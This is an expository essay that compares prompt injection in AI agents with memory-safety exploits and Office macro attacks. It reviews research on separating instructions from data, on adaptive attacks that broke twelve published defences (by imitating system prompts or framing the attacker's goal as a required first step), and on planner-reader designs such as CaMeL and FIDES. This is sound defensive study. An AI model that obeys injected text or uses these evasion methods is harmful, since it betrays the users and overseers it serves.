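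By 2012 Microsoft could make the feature compulsory. Its *PAE/NX/SSE2 Support Requirement Guide for Windows 8* explains that Windows 8 won't start on a processor without it. About 1% of computers running Windows 7 had the feature turned off, apparently because of a wrong firmware setting, and Windows 8 overrides that setting.

This conversion was much faster and easier than the telephone one, because a computer with the right processor and operating system was protected whatever other computers did. The hardware check had no measurable effect on speed. Most old programs also kept working, because the Windows program format had always included a flag for executable sections, and programmers had mostly set it correctly even when it had no effect.

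### Reusing the program's own code

Attackers could still overwrite the return address, so they pointed it at executable code already in memory instead of at their own bytes. In 1997 the security researcher Alexander Peslyak published an attack that jumped to a function in the standard C library, which most programs load. In a later technique, return-oriented programming, the attacker supplies a list of addresses that strings together short fragments of existing code, so the list works like a program without the attacker writing any machine code.

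One response, address space layout randomisation, puts code and data in different places each time a program or the system starts, so an attacker can't know in advance where a useful fragment will be. The PaX project, which made security patches for Linux, published a design in 2001, and Microsoft added the feature to Windows Vista. Microsoft's Windows 8 guide describes randomisation and non-executable memory as effective only when used together. Attackers can reuse code at known addresses if there is no randomisation, and they may be able to run their own code if data memory is executable.

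Randomisation depends on a secret, as AT&T's attempts to conceal its tones did. This secret is better because it changes, but a second flaw that leaks an address can reveal it. Pant and colleagues list a similar weakness in stack canaries, which StackGuard introduced in 1998. A canary is a value placed just before the return address, and the program stops if that value has changed when the function ends. An attacker who can read the value can write it back and pass the check.

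Control-flow checks compare each jump with the destinations that the program's design allows, so they don't rely on secrecy in the same way. One version, the shadow stack, keeps a second copy of every return address in a separate area and compares the two copies before the processor uses the address. An overflow that reaches the ordinary stack changes only one copy. This is closer to the Bell System's remedy than non-executable memory was, because it puts a trusted copy of the control signal where incoming data shouldn't be able to reach it.

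Pant and colleagues compare language models to shared-memory computers in the argument around their proof. They count about three decades from the discovery of the problem in those computers to mature defences.

### Removing the mistake

All these defences are meant for programs that still write data in the wrong place. Memory-safe languages try to prevent such writes. In Rust, for example, the compiler rejects many unsafe uses of memory, and the finished program checks lengths as it runs. A name that is too long for its space causes an error instead of overwriting whatever comes next. CERT.at considers memory-safe languages the best remedy because they no longer leave every length check to the programmer.

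Google has published the most useful figures on the effect of such languages. Its Android team began writing new low-level code in Rust but left most of the existing C and C++ in place. Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) explains that old code tends to have far fewer undiscovered flaws than new code. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's new vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the percentage didn't fall just because other flaws became more common.

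*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's 5 million or so lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++.

The thousandfold difference is imprecise because it rests on a single flaw in the Rust code, which researchers have had much less time to search. But even if that code had 49 more flaws, the rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++. About 4% of the Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers can do things the compiler can't check. At the C and C++ rate, those 200,000 lines alone would contain about 200 flaws.

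Rust also had benefits beyond security. Google's engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Bell's engineers also had reasons besides preventing fraud to separate signalling, and additional benefits like these probably make a security improvement much easier to adopt.

The flaw in the Rust code was a buffer overflow in an image library. Android's memory allocator would have made the flaw unexploitable anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, and a program that writes to a guard page crashes. Vander Stoep therefore wants to keep such defences, especially as C and C++ will remain in use.

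Hardware can also protect code that nobody is going to rewrite. With memory tagging, the processor attaches a small tag to each block of memory and a matching tag to the pointers that programs use to reach it. If a program follows a pointer into a block with a different tag, the processor stops it. Apple announced such a system, Memory Integrity Enforcement, in 2025. CERT.at expected it to eliminate writes outside a block's bounds but wanted to see how it worked in practice.

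Android's remaining flaws can be serious. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026), a post on Google's December 2026 security notes, lists a flaw that can make a video decoder write outside its memory and let an attacker run code without any action by the user. Google had no reports of anyone exploiting it.

### Programs inside documents

A buffer overflow requires a programming mistake, but Microsoft designed its office software to run code from documents. Macros are small programs stored inside a document. They can do useful work, such as filling in a monthly report, but they can also download and install other software. CERT.at calls the feature ill conceived because users saw documents as passive, while a macro had full access to the user's account.

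For years, Office disabled a document's macros by default and showed a warning with an "Enable Content" button. Criminals put text in their documents telling readers to click it, sometimes claiming that the contents would otherwise be invisible.

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA) in files from the internet. The new warning has no button to enable the macros. Some customers complained, and in July Microsoft withdrew the change. The Record reports that security experts criticised the withdrawal. Microsoft reinstated the block later that month. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, the rollout to its main group of subscribers began on 27 July 2022 and the slowest business channel followed in January 2023. Microsoft's project-planning program didn't get the block until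 August 2024.

### The Mark of the Web

The block depends on a label called the Mark of the Web. When someone saves an email attachment or downloads a file, Windows labels it with the zone it came from, such as zone 3 for the internet or zone 2 for trusted sites. Windows stores this label with the file but outside the document's contents.

When a user opens a marked document with macros, Office goes through a series of checks:

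1. If the file is in a folder that the user or company has designated as trusted, the macros run.
2. If a publisher that the computer trusts has signed the macros, they run.
3. If the company has set a policy for such files, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled this document's macros before the change, they still run.
5. Otherwise Office blocks them.

A user can also remove the mark by ticking a box in the file's properties. That takes more effort than pressing a button in a warning, but an attacker can still talk someone through it.

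The mark is easy to lose. Windows can keep it only on disks that use the NTFS file system, and many USB sticks don't, so files copied to them lose it. Files synchronised through the program for OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, never receive it. When attackers put a document inside a disk image or compressed archive, Windows marked the outer file, but the document inside could come out unmarked.

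### What attackers did next

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the security company Proofpoint, reports that the use of macros in email campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The figure is based on campaigns that Proofpoint analysed by hand. For VBA macros alone, Computer Weekly reports a fall from just under 70 campaigns in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022.

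The timing is odd because this period ended before the main rollout began. Proofpoint attributes the fall to criminals responding to Microsoft's announcements, which also covered an older kind of Excel macro. That is plausible, but the counts are small and one large group could change them a lot. In March 2022, the group behind the Emotet malware caused a spike in the older macros. The later figures are better evidence that the block worked. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Proofpoint's data showed almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021 and that macros barely appeared by 2023.

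Attackers moved to other file types. Campaigns using container files (such as ISO disk images and RAR archives) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175% over the same nine months. A shortcut looks like a link to a program, but it can also pass that program a long command, and CERT.at considers shortcuts as dangerous as program files.

These methods didn't last long either. IBM found that ISO files had fallen to 3% of container and archive deliveries in 2023, probably because email filters had adjusted. Early that year, several groups hid harmful files in documents for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. They largely stopped after March, and Microsoft began blocking dangerous embedded files in April. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* reports that criminals constantly tested new methods and that no single one replaced macros.

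One newer method, ClickFix, persuades people to run an attacker's command themselves. A web page imitates a routine check or repair and tells the visitor to copy the command and paste it into their computer, as VMRay describes. A label on a document can't prevent this, just as separate signalling couldn't stop the bus-terminal hustlers who used valid codes. Recorded Future (2026) reports that ransomware groups were still using ClickFix-style tricks in the first half of 2026.

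Most malicious email is no longer meant to run code on the recipient's computer. Microsoft (2026) found that 94–96% of malicious attachments and other payloads between April and June were designed to steal passwords, and only 4–6% delivered malware. Macro blocking doesn't fully explain this shift, because stolen passwords are also more useful now that companies keep so much of their work online.

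Attackers still use macros in targeted attacks. Lab52's *Operation MacroMaze* (2026) describes a campaign by APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, against organisations in Western and Central Europe. Recorded Future (2026) found related Word documents with macros, aimed at European diplomats, as late as April 2026.

### Which remedy is closer to an agent's problem

With non-executable memory, some regions of memory are marked as data, and the processor won't run code from them regardless of who supplied it. Macro blocking lets any document contain code but prevents that code from running if the document came from the internet.

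A processor reads data and runs code in different ways, so it can allow one and refuse the other. A language model has no such separate modes for the text in its token stream, so an agent reading a retrieved document is closer to Office opening a downloaded file than to a processor reading memory.

People sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a colleague's checklist, just as businesses want some macros to run. A ban on all instructions in documents would prevent this, but a rule based on where the document came from could allow it. The agent's software can usually identify the source because it fetched the document.

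Office has a large advantage over AI agents because it stores macros separately from a document's text. It can display a stranger's spreadsheet in full and block only the macros. Instructions in a web page are mixed in with the rest of the text, so they can be dependably refused only when the model requests an action. The page's provenance label would also have to stay attached through whatever the agent does with the text, since documents in containers escaped the macro block by losing their labels.

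### Memory and macros under the yardstick

For memory, the narrow channel lets a processor run machine code that arrived as data. Non-executable memory meets the first condition because the processor will not run such code. The second condition, which concerns nearly all equipment in use, is probably met for personal computers and phones. It is less certain for firmware, the built-in software that controls hardware, where Vander Stoep says many security measures are hard to apply.

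The protection does not fully meet the third condition, which rules out compatibility features that reopen the channel. Exec Shield, an early Linux version, relaxed the protection for an entire program if the program loaded one library that needed an executable stack. Programs can also request that the operating system make data in memory executable. Web browsers do this routinely because they compile scripts into machine code to run them faster. An attacker who can reuse existing code may be able to make the same request.

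If the channel includes any incoming data that can take control of a program, the channel fails even the first condition. A list of return addresses also acts as instructions, and it works wherever a suitable flaw gets past the other defences. Memory-safe languages could close this broader channel, but only in code written or rewritten in them.

Macro blocking meets the first condition only while a stranger's document keeps its mark. It falls short of the second because it applies only to Office on Windows, not on Macs, phones or the web. It clearly fails the third because macros still run in trusted folders and in documents where they were previously enabled. Macro attacks fell sharply anyway, probably because criminals who send documents in bulk can't count on many recipients to change the default settings.

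## Separating instructions from data inside the model

A processor that checks the no-execute bit will not run code stored on a memory page marked as data. Language models have no built-in equivalent, so researchers have tried to add one. Some mark untrusted text more clearly, while others retrain the model or change how it represents each token. In all these designs, untrusted text still enters the token stream, and the model's learned behavior still determines whether it follows instructions in that text.

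### Measuring separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of whether a model keeps the two apart. The researchers give the model a task, some data to work on and an unrelated question, called a probe. In one example, the task is to judge whether a passage about a disappointing product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. They run the model twice, with the probe first among its instructions and then in the data. A model that separates instructions from data should answer "murder" only in the first case.

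The formal version of the score is

sep = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where g is the model, s the task, d the data and x the probe. D measures how far apart two distributions of possible outputs are, and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero, because moving the probe would change nothing.

Computing this exactly would mean comparing the probabilities of every possible output, so the practical version checks whether a telltale word, such as "murder", appears in the output. It takes the cases where the word appears when the probe is an instruction, and gives the percentage of those where the word is absent when the probe is in the data.

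On 9,160 test cases, the models of the time scored between 13% and 73%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and GPT-4 scored only 21%. The test was harsh because it put the data in the user's message, and developers had trained these models to answer users. When Zverev and colleagues added a prompt explaining which part to obey, GPT-4's score rose to 95%, although GPT-4 had helped write the test. The model still answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored. The same approach raised the average for seven open models only from 37.5% to 52.6%.

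The probes are harmless trivia that nobody has tuned to get past a defence, so a high score doesn't show that a model can resist an attacker. A model also gets the same score whether it treats the probe as data or ignores it altogether.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, the Microsoft method from March 2024, changes only the prompt. Hines and colleagues tested three forms of it:

- **Delimiting** puts special symbols before and after a document and tells the model never to obey anything between them.
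- **Datamarking** replaces every space in the document with a special character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- **Encoding** converts the document into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

The test set contained 1,000 documents with planted instructions to reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed them in more than half of the documents without a defence. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, and datamarking cut it to about 3% when the task was to summarise. Encoding reduced it to zero on the same task, but GPT-3.5-Turbo made many more mistakes with encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

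They advised against delimiters because the other two forms worked better and were easy to apply. They also warned that an attacker who learned the symbols could insert them too. Datamarking is harder to forge because the software adds the marks after the attacker has written the text. But all the planted instructions were variations on one simple attack, and the models date from 2023. The results show that marks can help a model recognise a document, but not how it would respond to a more persuasive one.

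### Training a model to rank its sources

Marks work better if training has taught the model what they mean. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives priority to instructions from higher-ranked sources when they conflict with those from lower-ranked ones. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise the ranks in several model developers' documents. The developer's own rules rank highest, while tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files have no authority.

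Text quoted inside a user's message has no authority to give instructions either. This rule is awkward to apply because the quotation arrives under the user's role tag, so the model has to work out from the wording which parts are quoted.

Early results were poor. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model with this training, in which existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where a score of 1 means every attack succeeds. The attackers had not adapted their methods to the defence.

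StruQ marks the prompt with reserved markers, uses software to remove those markers from untrusted text, and trains the model to obey only the marked prompt. SecAlign keeps this arrangement but trains the model on pairs of answers to the same input, teaching it to prefer the answer that follows the legitimate instruction over the one that follows an injected instruction.

The attack success rates first reported for both methods were near zero. For a later version, Meta SecAlign, the reported rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether agents finish office-like tasks despite untrusted text meant to misdirect them. The agents use simulated email, banking, travel and team-chat tools, and the benchmark then checks the results, such as whether money has moved. Its standard attacks are fixed, so a defence faces the same wording each time.

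### Giving data its own embeddings

All the methods so far give a token the same embedding, or list of numbers, whether it comes from the user or a stranger. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) gives each source its own list of numbers, learned during training, and adds that list to the embedding of every token from that source.

ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data instead. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, split each embedding into pairs of numbers and turn every pair through 90 degrees:

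(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

An email program that used ASIDE would work like this:

1. The user asks the agent to find an invitation in last week's mail, and the software labels this request as an instruction.
2. The software fetches the emails and labels all their text as data.
3. The model looks up the usual embedding for every token, then rotates those labelled as data.
4. It processes the rotated and unrotated embeddings together, as one sequence.

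An attacker can write anything in an email but can't prevent the rotation, because the label isn't part of the text. The rotation is fixed and adds no trainable parameters, but developers have to fine-tune the model to use the difference between rotated and unrotated text. Zverev and colleagues did this with about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, none of which contained an attack.

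The ASIDE paper compared its method with ISE and with ordinary models that had markers and a prompt explaining them. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points across six open models. Qwen3 8B, one of the more recent, scored 45% with markers, 35% with ISE and 71% with ASIDE. So even with ASIDE, it answered more than a quarter of the probes it should have treated as data. These scores are newer than the 2024 ones, but they come from small models and reveal little about the largest commercial systems.

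ASIDE also reduced the success of ready-made injections, though unevenly. On one set of text-based attacks, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a set taken from the StruQ work, the rate fell from 47% to 8% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 43% to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B. ISE made almost no difference on average.

The rotation itself seems to cause the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words ordinary instruction embeddings and changed nothing else, the ASIDE model followed them nearly twice as often. They did not test ASIDE in multi-turn conversations or against an attacker who knew about it.

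### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence in use. A group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

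Their automated attacks repeatedly generate candidate texts, score how close each comes to the attacker's goal, and use the most promising ones to produce the next batch. In some experiments a language model learned by trial and error to write better attacks, and in others an evolutionary search varied earlier attempts. A few experiments used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the model's output. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

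| Defence | What it does | Success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Reserves markers and trains the model to obey one part | Every case tested |
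| Meta SecAlign | Trains on pairs of good and bad answers | 96% |
| Protect AI detector | Screens text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary screening service | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | Every case tested |
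| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The other ten deal with prompt injection. Of those ten, only Spotlighting, sandwiching, StruQ and Meta SecAlign are meant to make the model itself prioritise its real instructions. The other six look for attacks and block them.

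Many successful attacks avoided openly telling the model to ignore its instructions, and some presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Sandwiching doesn't help against these, because reminding the model of the user's task gives it another reason to complete the supposed first step. Most attacks against StruQ imitated a system prompt, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models tend to judge a passage's role by how it sounds, regardless of its tag.

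On a set of scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each.

This is strong evidence that none of the twelve defences is robust, because one reliable way around a defence is enough to show that it isn't. The percentages are harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own benchmark, so readers can't use the table to rank them. They also gave the attacker ample computing power and, against the detectors, a confidence score after every attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's agent gets no such feedback, but could practise on their own copy of the same product. The study didn't try to measure how much effort it takes to break a defence, which determines how many real attackers will bother.

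The study also leaves some designs untested. Nasr and colleagues mention only delimiters when they describe Spotlighting, and its inventors advised against that form, so datamarking and encoding may be harder to beat. The twelve defences did not include ISE, ASIDE or the instruction hierarchy on its own.

Other researchers have confirmed the result for trained models. Narisetty and colleagues report that a gradient-based attack reached success values of 0.80 to 1.00 against StruQ on two benchmarks. The same attack reached 0.46 and 0.88 against SecAlign. Another group designed an attack around the internal structure of StruQ, SecAlign and a successor, and it succeeded up to 85–95% of the time on prompts the group had not used for tuning.

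### Evidence from 2026

The strongest evidence for training comes from larger commercial models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran two automated attacks on 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals in AgentDojo. The stronger attack used a language model to write injections and revise them after seeing the agent's response. It succeeded 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but only about 5% of the time against GPT-5. On a looser measure that gave the attacker four independent attempts, it succeeded against GPT-5 30% of the time.

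Injections tuned on small open models also failed on GPT-5, so an attacker can't rely on a free model to prepare attacks on a commercial one. But anyone with an account could use GPT-5, so this adds expense more than it keeps attackers out. The rise in attack success between one attempt and four matters more, because an attacker can send as many emails as they like. Developers' own figures show a similar rise with repeated attempts.

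These results don't contradict those of Nasr and colleagues, who used different models and had much more computing power. Together, the results suggest that training has made casual attacks much less likely to work but doesn't stop a persistent attacker. Damianakis and Psounis say researchers now broadly agree that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable". That is a fair summary of opinion about current models, but it is not a proven result.

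### What the inseparability theorem proves

Pant and colleagues do offer a theorem. Their formula, which ties the lowest possible error in recovering a text's source to the total variation distance between trusted and untrusted representations, is only the beginning of their argument. The whole runs as follows:

1. If trusted and untrusted representations overlap, no method can always recover the source from the representation.
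2. A model computes its decisions through attention, which builds each internal state from a weighted mixture of others. Untrusted text therefore contributes to the states that determine whether the model calls a tool.
3. An attacker can express one request in a practically unlimited number of ways, for example by translating it, misspelling it or encoding it in base64. Training covers a finite number of them, so good behaviour in training guarantees nothing about the rest.
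4. No method that works only inside this shared process can therefore guarantee that the model's control decisions, such as tool calls and refusals, depend on the meaning of untrusted text and never on its wording.

The theorem doesn't rule out a model that responds correctly to every possible wording, even though nobody could prove from the training examples that it does.

The property in the last step is also a poor measure of security. A model could satisfy it by following every injected instruction, however the attacker phrased it. Rejecting a harmless document in base64 but accepting it in plain English would violate the property, even though no attacker had gained anything. The proof by Pant and colleagues therefore does not establish their conclusion that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible.

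Their evidence for overlap inside the model is weak too. They used maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far apart Llama 3.1 8B's representations of 300 system prompts and 300 user messages were at five depths. The two groups were closest at the embedding layer (0.61), furthest apart a quarter of the way through (0.91), and somewhat closer at the end (0.76). But two groups can be close without overlapping, so the total variation distance could still be 1. System prompts and user messages also differ in subject and style, which could account for much of the separation.

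In the same paper, Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two small models. Neither model followed the injected instructions, but the injections changed the length and framing of the answers. This supports the modest claim that untrusted text influences a model's output, as it must for the model to be useful.

The theorem does not apply to designs that enforce separation. These include separate encoders, external programs that approve actions, attention rules that keep untrusted text out of control decisions, and embeddings that carry a source tag that nothing can alter in any layer. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as an early example of the last design.

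The first step of the argument does not apply to ASIDE. Zverev and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, on examples where half the data fields contained instructions. With ASIDE, it classified every token correctly at the embedding layer. The same ASIDE model, Llama 3.1 8B, still followed 41% of the injections from the StruQ set. In an ordinary model, a classifier could also identify the source fairly reliably after several layers, and ordinary models follow injections too.

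Information about where text came from is therefore not enough to stop a model from obeying that text. The later steps of the argument still apply to ASIDE, since attention mixes rotated and unrotated tokens and the model learned to interpret the rotation from a finite set of examples. It is also doubtful that ASIDE's tag counts as unalterable, because the software applies it only once, at the start, and every later layer can change the result. Zverev and colleagues found that the model doesn't fully undo the rotation, but nothing prevents it from doing so. The theorem therefore doesn't show that security is impossible for models with source-specific representations, but it gives no reason to think they are secure.

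### What the defences cost

The simplest way for a model to avoid following instructions in untrusted text is to give that text less weight. In the 2024 separation tests, fine-tuning raised the open models' average separation score to 95.5%. It also made them worse at answering the same questions when these were given as proper instructions. Their average success rate on those questions fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 83% to 17%.

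*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines a less visible drawback, which is that a model can ignore inserted text that it should treat as data. If a user asks for a list of the universities in a document, and someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?", a model that obeys the inserted text answers "California". A model that treats the text as data correctly adds Stanford to the list, because the document mentions it. A model that skips the sentence leaves Stanford out. Ordinary security tests would count both the list with Stanford and the list without it as successes.

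The researchers built 1,168 cases of this kind from translation, editing, counting and extraction tasks, and ran them on 48 combinations of models, settings and defences. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is what remains after subtracting "treated as data" and "left out" from 100%, and covers refusals and muddled or incorrect answers. The researchers counted obedience separately because a model can translate a question and also answer it.

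| Defence | Obeyed | Treated as data | Left out | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 50.2% | 7.7% | 42.1% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 53.6% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 39.6% | 24.7% | 35.7% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% | 8.6% |
| Meta SecAlign | 0.7% | 67.0% | 26.1% | 6.9% |

DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt, is almost as secure as Meta SecAlign but drops the inserted text twice as often. That difference would matter to a company that translates contracts, because contracts contain many sentences that read like instructions.

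Hermon and colleagues conclude that no configuration achieves both high security and high fidelity. But they define fidelity as the share of answers that don't leave the text out, so a muddled answer counts as faithful. Under a stricter definition, which requires answers to treat the text as data, Meta SecAlign was both more secure and more faithful than the undefended model. ASIDE looks worse under that definition, because more than a third of its answers neither leave the text out nor treat it as data. This may be partly because ASIDE models usually receive light training compared with Meta's own version of Llama.

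The loss of fidelity can also be reduced. Hermon and colleagues gave a Meta SecAlign model further training that ranked treating the text as data best, leaving it out second and obeying it worst. On editing, a task left out of this training, the share of text treated as data rose from 43% to 81%, and the model still obeyed less than 1% of the probes. Letting commercial models reason for longer before answering also helped. The highest setting raised security by 12.6 percentage points on average and lowered fidelity by only 0.9.

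Some of the trade-off will remain whenever a model can't tell whether a passage is an attack. Let α be the probability that it is. Hermon and colleagues show that dropping the passage is the better choice when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing genuine content and C_sec is the cost of obeying an attack. If an agent can make payments and a hijacking would cost 99 times as much as a missing sentence, it should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. If the costs are the other way round, it should keep anything below 99%. A developer who trains one model for every customer can't know which of these applies.

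The researchers also adapted 252 scenarios in which agents use tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never carried out the attacker's action, but they left out the inserted content in 27% to 47% of cases. The researchers fixed all the probes in advance, so the perfect security scores don't measure resistance to adaptive attackers.

### Better marks on the same channel

Spotlighting, role tags and StruQ's markers are all in-band because they travel in the same sequence as the text they describe. Reserving the markers stops attackers from forging them, but attackers still got past StruQ by imitating the style of a system prompt, which software can't reserve.

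ASIDE comes closest to out-of-band signalling. Software sets its provenance label and keeps it outside the text, where an attacker can't reach it. But only the label has its own channel. The model still receives the user's request and a stranger's email in one sequence, and it can follow instructions from either.

A converted telephone trunk had no detector for a caller's 2,600 Hz tone. A model trained with ASIDE can still follow instructions in text whose embeddings have been rotated to mark it as data, though it has learned to do so less often. ASIDE resembles a no-execute bit that the processor doesn't always enforce.

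None of these methods meets the first condition for retiring a channel, which is that the receiver no longer acts on instructions in content. A model trained with Meta SecAlign obeyed 0.7% of fixed probes, but adaptive attacks on the same defence succeeded 96% of the time. But the receiver in an agent also includes the software that runs the model's tool calls, so a reference monitor (a program outside the model that checks each action against a policy) could still block actions that a misled model requests.

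## Enforcing the separation outside the model

A reference monitor can stop a misled model's tool call, but it needs a rule for deciding which calls to stop. Suppose a user tells an agent to "send the report to the address in the meeting notes". The notes are in a shared document, where an attacker has replaced the genuine address with their own and added an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. An ordinary agent reads the request and the notes in one token stream, so it will probably send the report to the attacker and may also forward the inbox.

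### A planner and a reader

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed dividing an AI agent into two models. He wanted an assistant that could work through an inbox without obeying a stranger's email telling it to delete everything.

The privileged model, or planner, reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model, or reader, reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software between the two stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the planner only their names. With the meeting notes, the agent would work like this:

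1. The planner calls for the notes. The software fetches them, stores them as `notes` and tells the planner that the variable exists.
2. The planner asks the reader to find the address in `notes`. The software stores the answer as `address`.
3. The planner calls the mail tool with `address` as the recipient. The software fills in the real address and sends the report.

The instruction to forward the inbox fails because only the reader receives it, and the reader can't send mail. The planner produces the same steps whatever the notes contain.

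The false address still gets through because the planner asked for the address in the notes and the reader returned it correctly. The attacker didn't have to mislead either model. Willison later praised a system called CaMeL partly because it addressed a flaw in the two-model design.

### How CaMeL runs a plan

Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in 2025. It keeps the planner and the reader but makes the planner write out its whole plan as a program. For the meeting notes, a simplified version might be:

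```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Where should the report go?", notes)
report  = find_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

CaMeL then handles the request in five stages:

1. The planner writes the program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, runs the program line by line.
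3. The interpreter gives every value a provenance label. The label on `notes` records that the text came from a shared document, and the label on `report` lists the people who may read it.
4. When the program computes one value from another, the new value inherits the old one's label. The interpreter therefore also labels `address` as coming from the shared document.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the call's arguments with a security policy. As TechSpot explains, it can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

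*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection from the first two stages control-flow integrity. If the planner wrote a branch, such as "if the notes mention a deadline, add it to the calendar", untrusted text can influence whether it runs, but it can't add a new branch. Nothing in the sample program forwards an inbox, so the attacker's instruction has no effect.

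Whether the false address works depends on the policy. A strict rule might accept a recipient only if the address came from the user. This would block the attacker's address, but it would also block the genuine one, because both come from the same document and have the same label. CaMeL would then have to ask the user, who might not notice that the address was wrong.

A rule based on who may read the report would cause fewer interruptions. The interpreter would send the report if the address belonged to someone on a list of permitted readers, and stop the call if it belonged to an outsider. An attacker could still redirect the report to the wrong colleague, but that would usually do much less harm. The rule needs an accurate list of readers, and it would also stop the call when the user wants to send the report to a new client.

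### What CaMeL costs

On AgentDojo, the benchmark of office-like tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues cite these figures from the CaMeL paper and add that no attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

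Other models have lost more than a modest seven percentage points. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it completed 30.9% of AgentDojo tasks, half of the undefended agent's 61.9%. They let the planner make only three attempts at each program instead of the usual ten, but this accounts for little of the gap, since the CaMeL paper reported about 35% for this model.

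The planner has to write a program for documents it will never see, and weaker models make more mistakes in doing so. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a version for several cooperating agents and found that the performance loss tended to shrink as models became more capable. CaMeL's performance loss should therefore have fallen since o3, at least on tasks that can be planned in advance.

### FIDES

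FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also tracks labels but doesn't require a complete program at the start. It lets the planner choose one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and it hides only the results that the planner shouldn't read. If an email's date is trustworthy but its body isn't, the planner receives the date, with a variable name in place of the body.

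Each piece of data has a label for integrity, which concerns who could have written it, and one for confidentiality, which concerns who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the labels combine too:

writers(x + y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann and Ben may read the report, and Ben and Carla may read the notes, only Ben may read a summary of both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that systems often reduce these labels to two levels, such as trusted and untrusted.

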